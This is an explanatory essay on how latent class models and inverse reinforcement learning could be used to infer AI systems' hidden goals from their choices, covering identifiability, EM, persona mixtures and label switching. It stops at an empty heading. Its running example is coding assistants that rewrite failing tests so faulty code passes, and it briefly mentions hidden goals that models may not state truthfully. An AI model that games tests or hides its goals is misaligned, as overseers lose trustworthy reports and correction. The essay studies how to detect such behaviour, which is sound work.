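# Identifying an agent's hidden goals from its choices: what latent class models show about value learning

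## Latent class models and the problem of inferring goals

A latent class model is a statistical model for tables of categorical answers, such as yes and no replies to a survey. It assumes that respondents belong to a small number of unobserved groups, and that each group has its own probabilities of giving each answer. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced the model in 1950, using a study of American soldiers in the Second World War as his example. Social scientists have since used it to look for types of people in opinion surveys, voting records and consumer purchase data. Fienberg, Rinaldo and colleagues (2007) note in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data* that it has more recently spread to computational biology and machine learning.

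Researchers who study AI systems face a similar problem. They can observe a system's choices across many situations and want to infer the goal behind them. If systems with different goals choose differently, a table of their choices should contain evidence of those goals, much as a table of survey answers contains evidence of the groups. How much latent class models can help depends on two separate inferences, and the first is easiest to see in its original setting.

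### Two journals and a hidden class

In their 1968 book *Latent Structure Analysis*, Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry imagine asking 1,000 people whether they read journal A and whether they read journal B.

| | All 1,000 people | 500 with more education | 500 with less education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read both journals | 260 | 240 | 20 |
| Read only A | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| Read only B | 140 | 60 | 80 |
| Read neither | 360 | 40 | 320 |

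The first column shows a link between the two habits. Half of the people read A and 40 per cent read B, so about 200 people would read both if the habits were unrelated, but 260 do. Education accounts for the surplus. Among the 500 people with more education, 80 per cent read A and 60 per cent read B. Multiplying these rates gives 48 per cent, or 240 people, which is exactly the number who read both. Among the other 500, 20 per cent read each journal and 4 per cent, or 20 people, read both. Within either group, knowing that someone reads A does not help predict whether they read B.

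Suppose now that nobody recorded anyone's education, so only the first column is available. A statistician can still propose that the 1,000 people come from two groups and that the habits are unrelated within each group. Each group is a *hidden class*, an unobserved group of respondents who share the same answer probabilities. A *respondent* is whatever produces one row of answers, which here means a person but could also mean a trained AI model or a single run of one. An *item* is one question or choice situation put to a respondent, and it fills one column of the table of answers. The *class profile* is the set of probabilities that a member of the class gives each answer to each item, and the *class share* is the proportion of respondents in the class. In the journal example, both shares are 0.5. Members of the first class have a 0.8 probability of reading A and 0.6 of reading B, and members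 of the second have a 0.2 probability of reading each.

The model also assumes *local independence*, meaning that answers to different items are statistically independent within a class. Andrich (1991), in *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis*, explains that the independence is called "local" because the zero correlation holds among people in the same class, whatever the correlation in the whole sample.

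With that assumption the model comes down to one line of arithmetic. Within a class, the probability of a whole row of answers is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. To get the probability of the row in the whole population, multiply each class's product by the class share and add up:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Σ s(c) × p₁(x₁ | c) × p₂(x₂ | c) × … × pₙ(xₙ | c)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the answers to n items, the sum runs over the classes c, s(c) is the share of class c, and p₁(x₁ | c) is the probability that a member of class c gives answer x₁ to the first item. For people who read both journals the sum is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.26, which matches the 260 people in the table. Each possible row has one such equation, and statisticians call them the accounting equations.

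The equations don't determine what kind of thing the hidden class is. In the opening chapter of Hagenaars and McCutcheon's *Applied Latent Class Analysis* (2002), the statistician Leo Goodman takes a table of 1,660 people in which lower parental status goes with worse mental health, and supposes that a hidden trait, "favorable endowment", fully accounts for the link. The trait might belong to the family and affect both the parents' status and the child's health. Or it might belong to the individual, so that the parents' status affects the trait, which in turn affects health. In both cases the two observed variables are independent within each class, so the formula is the same.

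### Identifiability, scarce data and estimation

To use the model, an analyst has to run the formula backwards, from the frequencies of the rows to the shares and profiles. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes the study of identifiability as starting from a hypothetical in which the analyst knows the exact distribution of the observable data, as if from an endless supply of respondents. The parameters are *identifiable* if only one set of them could have produced that distribution. Sets that differ only in how the classes are named count as the same, since swapping the names doesn't change the data. For most practical purposes, Allman and colleagues accept a weaker, "generic" version of the definition, which allows exceptions on a set of parameter values of measure zero.

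The journal table fails the test. Suppose the two classes are still equal in size, but members of the first read each journal with probability 0.7, while members of the second read A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1. The accounting equations again give 0.26 for both journals, 0.24 for A alone, 0.14 for B alone and 0.36 for neither. Even with a survey of a billion readers, we could not distinguish this account from the one based on education. Both belong to the *non-identified set*, which contains all the parameter values that produce the same distribution of observable data. A record of everyone's education would show which account describes the two educational groups, but the table doesn't include that information.

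Having too few respondents is a different problem, and adding more solves it, though the number needed can be very large. In the encyclopedia article *Latent Structure*, Madansky works through a case with three yes-or-no items and two classes, in which exact probabilities do determine the parameters. The larger class holds 75 per cent of respondents, who say yes to the three items with probabilities 0.50, 0.33 and 0.33. For the smaller class, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.67 and 0.25. Madansky then takes a sample of 40 in which every count is within one person of its expected value. From this sample, a classical estimation method gives one class of 77 per cent, with probabilities of a yes of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.29, and another of 23 per cent, with 0.82, 0.23 and 0.42. These estimates are badly off, whichever estimated class is matched to which true one. For large samples, Madansky gives the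 variance of the estimated class share as about 1,115 divided by the number of respondents, so a standard error of five percentage points would take about 446,000 respondents.

Analysts usually estimate the parameters by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the shares and profiles that make the observed data most probable. If they knew everyone's class, they could do this by counting. Because they don't, they commonly use the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) named and set out in general form in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*. It alternates between guessing memberships and refitting profiles. For the journal table, a rough first guess might be two equal classes, with members of the first reading each journal with probability 0.7 and members of the second with probability 0.3. Under that guess, a person who reads both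 journals belongs to the first class with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The probability is 0.5 for a person who reads just one journal and 0.16 for a person who reads neither. The algorithm divides each person between the classes in these proportions, then counts the fractions as memberships. The first class now has a share of 0.47 and a profile of 0.73 for A and 0.62 for B, and the next round starts from these numbers. Dempster and colleagues proved that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. The algorithm can still stop at a peak that is not the highest, so Linzer and Lewis, in *poLCA*, the manual of a software package for latent class analysis, advise users to run it several times. On the journal table, where many parameter values fit perfectly, where it stops depends on the starting guess.

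### Rewards, policies and noisy choice

The agent could also be an AI system instead of a journal reader. A coding assistant has to make a program pass its tests, and one test keeps failing. The assistant can repair the fault in the program, report the failure to the user, or rewrite the test so that the faulty program passes. A *reward function* gives outcomes or actions a numerical score, which an analyst models the agent as trying to maximise. In this example, repairing scores 2, reporting 1 and rewriting 0. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. If the assistant's policy were always to take the option with the highest score, it would repair the fault every time.

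Few agents are so consistent. The usual way to allow for lapses is *Boltzmann choice*, in which an agent picks options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, so that better options are likelier but not certain:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The rationality parameter β controls how strongly differences in value affect the choice. When β is 1, the assistant repairs the fault in 67 per cent of cases, reports it in 24 per cent and rewrites the test in 9 per cent. When β is 0, it picks each option a third of the time, and when β is 3, it repairs the fault in 95 per cent of cases. When one choice leads to others, the value of an action also includes the rewards the agent can expect later.

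*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats Boltzmann choice as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers infer a reward function from people's comparisons of two outputs and ordinarily hold β fixed. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one argument for the model, which is that Boltzmann choice is the most random of all the ways of choosing that reach a given average reward, so it makes the fewest further assumptions about the chooser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) replies that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible. In random-utility models, for example, a chooser adds a random disturbance to the value of each option and then takes the option with the highest total. This is equivalent to Boltzmann choice for one particular distribution of the disturbance,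 but not for others.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for an agent whose behaviour is optimal, and later methods allow for noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any such method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the policy follows from the reward function, and that even then several reward functions typically fit one policy. They also distinguish using the method to imitate behaviour from using it to learn what an agent's goals are. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a demonstration can accept a wrong reward function as long as the copy is good, but a search for hidden goals needs the correct one.

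### From choices to profiles, and from profiles to goals

Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 versions of the coding assistant, whose training differed in ways that nobody recorded. Half of them have the scores above. The other half favour passing the test quickly, with scores of 2 for rewriting the test, 1 for repairing the fault and 0 for reporting it. With β at 1, they rewrite the test in 67 per cent of cases, repair the fault in 24 per cent and report it in 9 per cent. Pooled, the 1,000 assistants repair in 45 per cent of cases, rewrite in 38 per cent and report in 17 per cent, although no single assistant behaves like that. If the researcher fitted one reward function to the pooled figures, they would conclude that the systems slightly prefer repairing to rewriting, which is false of both halves.

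Inferring goals from choices therefore takes two steps. The first is to estimate the class profiles and class shares from the observed choices. The researcher puts the assistants through a number of situations, records each assistant's choices as one row of a table, and tries to recover the two halves from the table. This is Lazarsfeld's problem with trained models in place of people and choice situations in place of questions, and the accounting equations apply unchanged if local independence holds. Each half of the assistants is a *goal class*, a hidden class whose members share a goal that is meant to explain their choices.

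The second step infers the goal behind a class profile by looking for the scores that produced the figures of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. This step has no counterpart in a categorical table. Lazarsfeld's study of soldiers aimed to measure ethnocentrism with three questions about America's allies, covering their strength, their help and American supplies to them. Madansky comments that a two-class model would probably separate ethnocentric soldiers from the rest, but that the classes might have no reasonable interpretation. The model could fit just as well in that case. Someone attaches the name "ethnocentric" to a profile after reading it, and no equation connects the name to the numbers.

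A reward function, by contrast, does appear in an equation. Together with β, it generates the whole profile and predicts choices in situations that nobody has tried. For example, if the fault can no longer be repaired, an assistant with the first set of scores should, in 73 per cent of cases, report the failure rather than rewrite the test. A latent class model can't make this prediction, because it treats the new situation as a new item with its own free probabilities. Inferring a goal means claiming more than a profile contains, and the extra content has to come from the behavioural model.

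Some current methods take both steps at once. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) assumes a small set of reward functions with a Boltzmann policy for each, as *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) did, and fits the set with an EM algorithm. Each round estimates which reward function is in force at each moment, then refits the reward functions, where Lazarsfeld's model would refit free profiles. Sheng and colleagues recovered three reward functions from the movements of ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 nodes, and they interpret these as seeking water, going home and exploring. Fitting everything together is convenient, but it makes errors harder to trace. If the method returns the wrong goal, the data may have failed to separate the classes, or the behavioural model may have attached the wrong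 reward function to a correct profile.

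## What counts as a respondent when the subject is an AI system

Each class share in Lazarsfeld's model is a proportion of a population, which in a survey consists of people. The choice of population is less obvious for an AI system. The 1,000 coding assistants were separately trained models, but a researcher is more likely to have a single model and a record of thousands of its conversations. Whether the table has any classes to recover depends on what produced its rows.

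The probabilities in a class profile can also be interpreted in two ways, which Holland (1990), writing about statistical models of test answers, calls "random sampling" and "stochastic subject". Suppose that 80 per cent of a class say they read journal A. Under the random sampling interpretation, each member either reads it or doesn't, and 0.8 is the chance of drawing a reader. Under the stochastic subject interpretation, each member has a 0.8 probability of saying yes. We can't distinguish the two with a survey that asks everyone once.

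In 1959, Lazarsfeld used a thought experiment to explain what it means for one person to have a probability of giving a certain answer. Borsboom (2003) discusses it in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, erases his memory of being asked, and repeats this many times to find the proportion of favourable answers. This wouldn't work with real people, who learn, get tired and become familiar with the questions, but an interviewer can do it with a language model by opening a new conversation each time.

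### Many models, each with a fixed goal

A population of separately trained models is the closest equivalent to a survey sample. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a small maze. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. A latent class model of these results would treat each agent as a respondent and each pair as an item, and a class's share would be the proportion of random seeds that lead to a given preference.

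The agents' preferences differed because training did not determine them. An agent sees separate red, green and blue channels, and a white line shows up in all three, so the agent can learn to find the line through any of them. In a related experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line, which is visible in red and green. When offered a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, as two goal classes would. But many had no strong preference, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek interpret as a sign that those agents had learned through both channels. Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one seed in 512 produces such an agent, about four in five samples of 100 agents would contain none.

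With 1,000 mazes per pair, each agent's choice rate is accurate to about three percentage points. A researcher can therefore group the agents by their measured profiles without the accounting equations, which Lazarsfeld needed because each soldier answered each question only once.

The class shares hold only for one training procedure, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to repeat such an experiment with frontier models. The alternative is to collect existing models, as Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) did with 50 language models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. Such a collection can reveal differences between models, but its class shares would mostly reflect which models the researcher happened to include.

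### One model in many characters

A single model might also contain a population. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. If different runs take up different characters, each run is a respondent. *R²A* (2026), which proposes a method for learning such personas, puts the idea in a formula:

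P(behaviour | task, instructions) = ∫ q(z | task, instructions) × P(behaviour | task, z) dz

Here z is the persona, q is the probability of adopting it, and the integral runs over all personas. This is close to the accounting equation, with personas in place of classes, except that q depends on the task, whereas Lazarsfeld's class shares are the same for every item. If a request for malware tends to bring out one persona and a request for a poem another, the columns for those two requests reflect different mixtures of personas, and no single set of shares fits both.

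The same weights can produce different preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, estimated a utility for each task from models' choices between pairs of tasks. When they prompted Gemma-3-27B to play an evil persona, its utilities correlated at −0.146 with those of the default Assistant. But the prompt assigned the persona, so the class was known from the start. A hidden class would be a persona that some runs adopt without instructions.

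A run can also change character partway through. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity associated with a language model might count as a mind. Their candidates include the model, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the persona. They point out that a jailbreak can make a conversation proceed as though the model had suddenly acquired a new character. A row of data with answers from before and after the change mixes two classes and fits neither profile.

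A researcher can easily collect answers that are unsuited to a latent class model. Suppose the coding assistant adopts a careful character in half its runs and a hasty one in the other half. The careful character rewrites a failing test with probability 0.09, and the hasty one with probability 0.67. If the researcher presents each test in a new conversation, the character is drawn again for every answer. The assistant then rewrites each test in 38 per cent of cases, and because nothing links one answer to another, the researcher can't detect the two characters. If all the tests go into one conversation, the character may stay the same, but earlier answers can influence later ones and violate local independence. A better method is to let a run begin, copy its text, and present each test in a separate copy, so that the answers share a history without affecting one another.

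### One model with one goal

Suppose now that the assistant has the same goal in every run, but the observer doesn't know which of two goals it is and gives each a probability of 0.5. The observer's forecast for a row of answers has the same form as the accounting equation, with these probabilities in place of class shares. But 0.5 describes the observer's belief, not the share of runs with each goal.

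The difference appears in the covariance between items, which is the rate of two yeses together minus the product of the separate rates. For two classes with shares s and 1 − s, the accounting equation gives

covariance = s × (1 − s) × d₁ × d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the classes in the probability of a yes to each item. In the journal example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06, which is the surplus of 60 readers. For an equal mixture of careful and hasty assistants facing two failing tests, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.08. The mixture rewrites both tests in 23 per cent of cases, against 14 per cent if the two choices were unrelated. With a single hasty assistant, s is 1 and the covariance is zero. It rewrites both tests in 45 per cent of runs, which is just 0.67 × 0.67.

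Repeated sampling can measure the assistant's own profile to any desired precision. For example, 10,000 independent runs estimate its rewriting rate to within about one percentage point. But the runs don't show how common its goal is among assistants, or what an assistant with another goal would do. An analyst could add a second class with any profile and a share of zero, or with the same profile and any share, without changing any predicted frequency. These models all belong to the non-identified set.

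The observer can still find the goal by matching the measured profile to known candidate profiles, for instance those of reference systems, which are models trained to have a known goal. If one candidate rewrites with probability 0.09 and the hasty one with probability 0.67, seven rewrites in ten runs favour the hasty goal by about 60,000 to 1. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) applies four standard classifiers to a similar problem, identifying a language model from its questionnaire answers, including across Chinese and English. The classifiers can only identify models on their list.

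An incomplete list of candidate goals could badly mislead the observer. Suppose that the assistant rewrites in 40 per cent of 10,000 runs. The evidence then overwhelmingly favours a candidate with a rewrite rate of 67 per cent over one with a rate of 9 per cent, though both are clearly wrong. Repeated sampling gives a precise enough profile for the observer to reject both, provided that they check how well each candidate fits as well as which ranks higher. They also need to run the candidates and the assistant at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's answers are.

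### Whether goals come in classes

Even a real population of goals might not divide into groups. Suppose assistants put different weights on finishing quickly, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an assistant with weight w rewrites a failing test with probability w. Each assistant faces three tests. Half of the assistants rewrite any given test, a third rewrite both tests in any given pair, and a quarter rewrite all three. Two equal classes, whose members rewrite with probabilities 0.21 and 0.79, would produce exactly the same frequencies. Neither class describes the many assistants with weights near 0.5, but giving the same three tests to more assistants would not reveal the mistake.

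A fourth test distinguishes the two accounts. In the graded population, 20 per cent of assistants rewrite exactly two of the four, while the two-class model predicts 17 per cent. But adding a third class would restore a perfect fit for up to five tests, and a fourth class for up to seven. An analyst who keeps finding more classes as tests are added may be dividing a continuous trait into pieces, in which case no number of classes is correct.

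The evidence on AI systems is mixed. Across 45 questionnaires, Plisiecki and colleagues found that one component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in their models' scores. Either a single graded dimension or two well-separated groups of models would produce such a dominant component, because the method they used, principal component analysis, describes any data by continuous scales. It is also unclear whether the component concerns goals, since the researchers connect it partly with how readily a model endorses statements about subjective states and bodily experiences.

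Beckmann and Butlin discuss a study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and compared the resulting internal activations. In Gemma 2 27B, just four dimensions explained 70 per cent of the variation between roles, so the roles seem to occupy a fairly simple continuous space. Beckmann and Butlin also consider the hypothesis that this space has stable regions into which a model tends to settle. If so, describing roles as classes and describing them by degree would both be partly right. An "evil" persona that recurs without explicit prompting is a good candidate for such a region. The space between regions may not be empty, since many of the maze agents fell between the two colours.

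### Classes that correspond to nothing

A continuous trait is one way the model can be wrong. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* describes the general problem. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution. Under technical conditions, fitting such a model to enough data recovers the right parameters. A mis-specified model still returns its best fit, but the hidden quantity in that fit need not match anything real. Steinhardt's example is a consumer who prefers cold drinks on warm days, when the data contain no temperatures. Fitting a utility function to these data may assign the effect of temperature to another variable that correlates with warm weather, or move the drinks' utilities closer together to account for the unexplained variation. In either case, the result is not the consumer's real utility function, and more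 data of the same kind doesn't correct it.

A latent class model can find classes that don't exist because it assumes local independence, meaning that answers are unrelated within a class. It can therefore explain a correlation between items only by putting respondents in different classes. Suppose an assistant with a single disposition answers two nearly identical questions in each conversation. It says yes to the first with probability 0.5, then repeats its answer for consistency. Half the conversations contain two yeses and half contain two noes. Two equal classes fit these data perfectly, one that always says yes and one that always says no, even though the assistant had the same disposition in every conversation and favoured neither answer.

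Context can create classes too. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 language models choose between standard and premium versions of products. Some prompts framed the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, and others as a practical matter. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was framed as a pleasure, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. Higher prices reduced premium choices and higher quality increased them, so the choices weren't erratic.

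If these framings appeared in a shopping assistant's ordinary conversations and nobody recorded them, a latent class analysis could find a luxury-loving class and a thrifty class. If the assistant chose premium products 60 per cent of the time under one framing and 25 per cent under the other, and the framings were equally common, it would choose premium for both of two products in 21 per cent of conversations, compared with 18 per cent if the choices were unrelated. The classes would reflect a real difference between the prompts, but the assistant may have only one goal if it has a stable rule for responding to context.

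Steinhardt proposes that an inferred quantity should predict well in a wide variety of situations, including ones unlike those that produced the data. The shopping classes fail this standard once the researcher removes the framing. A goal class should still predict well after such a change.

### A latent variable that predicts: Smolin and Wilder on beliefs

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) applied this kind of standard to beliefs. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In each case, the models judged one unknown fact with two possible values: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average outcome.

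For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs: one numerical probability, two judgements on five-step scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One of the decisions was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 used four different thresholds, each stated in three ways. For the 20 per cent threshold, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another offered a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise, and a third made a missed case four times as bad as a needless screening. An agent that maximises expected value would switch from no to yes at the same believed probability of disease in all three.

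Their statistical model supposes that the language model has a single degree of belief z in each case, between 0 and 1, and that the 16 outputs are independent given z. This is local independence with a graded variable in place of a class. For yes-or-no decision j,

logit P(yes | z) = aⱼ + bⱼ × logit(z), with bⱼ above 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The probability of a yes therefore rises with belief. The numerical report fixes the scale, because the model assumes that its average equals z.

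Smolin and Wilder fitted this model separately for each language model and domain, keeping 20 per cent of the cases for testing. In each test case, they estimated z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variance. Less capable models scored much lower. For the most capable models, predictions also stayed accurate in domains and ways of stating the decision that were left out of the fitting, the harder test that Steinhardt recommends.

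Smolin and Wilder also tried a two-dimensional latent variable, in case the outputs reflected another belief or disposition. Adding the second dimension barely changed predictive performance in any of the 27 combinations of language model and domain. One graded quantity therefore seems to be enough, though the design makes that result more likely because all the prompts in a case concern the same unknown fact.

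Each row in this table comes from one language model facing one case, so the population is a set of cases. If a model treats a missed disease as worse than a needless screening, it presumably does so for every patient, so that preference is reflected in the constants aⱼ and bⱼ and not in z. In terms of goals, each fit therefore has one respondent with one profile.

A further experiment showed that beliefs belong partly to the model and partly to the individual run. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases per domain and had two language models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. They then sampled five independent probability reports from each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in reports on the same case was associated with differences in the preceding reasoning. When they extended the method to all 16 outputs, answers from a different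 piece of reasoning still helped prediction, but answers from the same piece generally helped more.

The same branching method could show whether a goal varies between runs, but the rest of the design would have to change. The rows would need to come from different models, or from branches of different runs, all facing the same cases. The prompts would have to leave the payoffs open, whereas those for 12 of the 13 decisions specified how to decide or what was at stake. The researcher would also have to measure belief separately, because a model may decline to screen a patient either because it assigns a low probability to illness or because it gives little weight to a missed case. If that probability is 10 per cent, screening is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least nine times as bad as a needless screening. The plain decision comes closest to this design, since the probability at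 which a model answers yes half the time implies how it weighs the two errors.

An anchor for the scale would be harder to find for goals. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, the numerical probability alone retained over 90 per cent of the predictive performance they obtained from all the other outputs together. The obvious counterpart would be the model's stated goal, but a model with a hidden goal may not state it truthfully.

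## Label switching, and what the names of the classes mean

The data don't determine which class in a latent class model is number 1 either. Suppose that in a new population of coding assistants, 70 per cent belong to a class that rewrites a certain failing test with probability 0.9, and 30 per cent to a class that rewrites it with probability 0.2. The accounting equation gives an overall rewriting rate of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, whichever class is numbered first. The probability of every possible row of answers also stays the same, because the equation has one term per class and the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum. But each class has to keep its own share and profile. If the two classes swapped profiles and kept their shares, the rate would be 0.41.

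There are r! ways to number r classes (r × (r − 1) × … × 1), so every solution with r distinct classes has r! copies: two for two classes, six for three and 720 for six. Redner and Walker (1984), in *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm*, call the exchange of labels "label switching" and note that it can occur even when a model is identifiable. The lecture notes *Mixture Models, Latent Variables and the EM* call it the trivial one of two identification problems. The journal table has the other problem, because its rival solutions differ in how often each class reads each journal, not just in how the classes are numbered.

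### Harmless in one fit, misleading in an average

An analyst who fits the model once by maximum likelihood can ignore the relabelled copies of the solution. The EM algorithm reaches one of them, and Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015) note in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* that the conclusions are the same whichever one it reaches. Redner and Walker give conditions under which, with enough data, every other maximum likelihood estimate is a relabelled copy of the one that converges to the true parameter values.

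Label switching becomes a problem when an analyst combines several fits. Suppose a company refits the model every month as it trains new assistants, and the share of class 1 drops from 0.7 to 0.3. The population may have changed, or the algorithm may have listed the same two classes in the other order. If the order changed, a company that follows a rule such as "release only members of class 2" could release the wrong assistants. Simulation studies have the same problem because they fit one model to many artificial datasets. *Skew t Mixture Latent State-Trait Analysis* excluded fits in which the first class had a share between 40 and 60 per cent, and inspected those in which its share was below 40 per cent for signs of a swap.

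Bayesian analysis routinely combines fits. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible shares and profiles, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. A computer then usually draws thousands of parameter sets from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates each set from the one before, and the analyst averages the draws. If the prior treats the classes alike, the posterior gives the same probability to every copy of a fit that differs only in how the classes are labeled.

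Suppose the example has enough assistants, and enough tests per assistant, to determine everything except the order of the classes. Half of the posterior then lies close to the solution with the larger class first, and half lies close to the same solution with the classes swapped. The average share of class 1 is (0.7 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.5, and its average probability of rewriting the test is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55. Class 2 has the same averages. These averages aren't a solution, because two classes that both rewrite with probability 0.55 would give an overall rate of 0.55, when the true rate is 0.69. Each assistant also appears to have an even chance of belonging to either class, even if it rewrote every test it faced.

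Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005) show this in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, using measurements of 1,000 crabs that Karl Pearson analysed in 1894 as a possible mixture of two subspecies. The two classes had the same average, and every crab's probability of belonging to the first class was close to one half, although the draws clearly clustered around two different values. *Profile‐likelihood Bayesian model averaging for two‐sample summary data Mendelian randomization* describes a medical application in which the averages for two effects were 0.13 and 0.18. Sorting the draws into two clusters gave estimates of 0.90 and −0.59. Anyone using only the averages would have reported two small positive effects and missed the negative one.

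The averages can also look sensible because the sampler got stuck in one copy of the solution. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 observations from four well-separated groups and ran a common MCMC method, the Gibbs sampler, for 150,000 steps. It found all four groups but visited only one of the 24 copies. They consider this a failure, because a sampler that can't move between copies might also miss a solution that differs in more than its labels. Adding a step that randomly shuffles the labels would make the sampler visit every copy, but it would also hide the evidence that the sampler gets stuck.

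### Keeping the labels straight

The simplest remedy is an ordering constraint, such as a rule that class 1 is always the larger class. This works when the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and there is plenty of data. But if the true shares were 0.52 and 0.48, and the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule would put the classes in the wrong order in about a third of the draws. The average rewriting probabilities would then be about 0.66 and 0.44 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. Ordering the classes by their rewriting probability would avoid the problem here, but an analyst with 30 items and five classes may not find any single quantity that separates all the classes.

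A standard dataset on the speeds of 82 galaxies shows how much the choice can matter. Jasra and colleagues fitted six classes and ordered them by average speed. The second and fifth classes averaged 16.5 and 25.6 thousand kilometres per second. When they instead matched the classes by which galaxies belonged to them, the averages were 19.0 and 22.9. Several classes had similar average speeds, so sorting by speed mixed them up and pushed their averages apart. Jasra and colleagues point out that imposing a constraint, such as this ordering, changes the prior, and that different constraints correspond to different models.

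Relabelling algorithms use the draws themselves to choose the order of the classes. Stephens (1997) developed one in *Bayesian Methods for Mixtures of Normal Distributions*. It first calculates, for each draw, the probability that each respondent belongs to each class. It then averages these probabilities over all the draws, reorders the classes in each draw to match the average as closely as possible, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If 60 per cent of the draws happen to list the larger class of assistants first, the average will be closer to that order, and the algorithm will swap the classes in the other 40 per cent to match.

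The result can depend on the starting order. When Stephens ran this algorithm on the galaxy data from ten starting points, it reached several different solutions, though they were very similar in substance. The software package described in *label.switching* (2015) offers eight relabelling methods. One of them, from Sperrin, Jaki and Wit's *Probabilistic relabelling strategies for the label switching problem in Bayesian mixture models* (2010), assigns probabilities to the possible orders of a draw instead of choosing one. All of these methods work on draws that the sampler has already produced. *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) objects that they can't guarantee that the sampler explored the copies adequately, and proposes sampling from a region that contains just one copy of each solution.

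An analyst can also avoid labels by asking questions whose answers don't depend on them, such as whether two assistants belong to the same class. From the single test in the example, the probability that they do is 0.84 if both rewrote it and 0.27 if only one did. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) recommends letting the labels switch freely and then building a "consensus clustering", a single grouping of the respondents that best reflects what the draws have in common. This is often enough to decide which assistants to investigate together, but it doesn't directly give the profile of a class. Jasra and colleagues also warn that finding the best label-free answer can take a lot of computation, with a separate calculation for each question.

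The last remedy is to use outside knowledge. Redner and Walker describe halibut of a given age, whose lengths follow a mixture of one distribution for males and another for females. Determining a halibut's sex is expensive, but a few fish of known sex would show which distribution belongs to which sex. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models* (2026) states that, with two classes, known members settle the labels provided that both classes can appear among them. For AI systems, reference systems could play this role. They would not help estimate the class shares, because the researcher decides how many of each to train. They could also mislead, because a training target is not proof of a goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents shared a training target but ended up with different preferences.

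A researcher could also use a known answer to one item, instead of a known respondent, to tell which class is which. If the researcher is sure that assistants with the careful goal never delete a user's files to make a test pass, a class that often does so can't be the careful one. But if neither class ever deletes files, the item doesn't distinguish them. And a researcher who is wrong about how careful assistants behave will name the classes the wrong way round.

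### Naming a class and interpreting it

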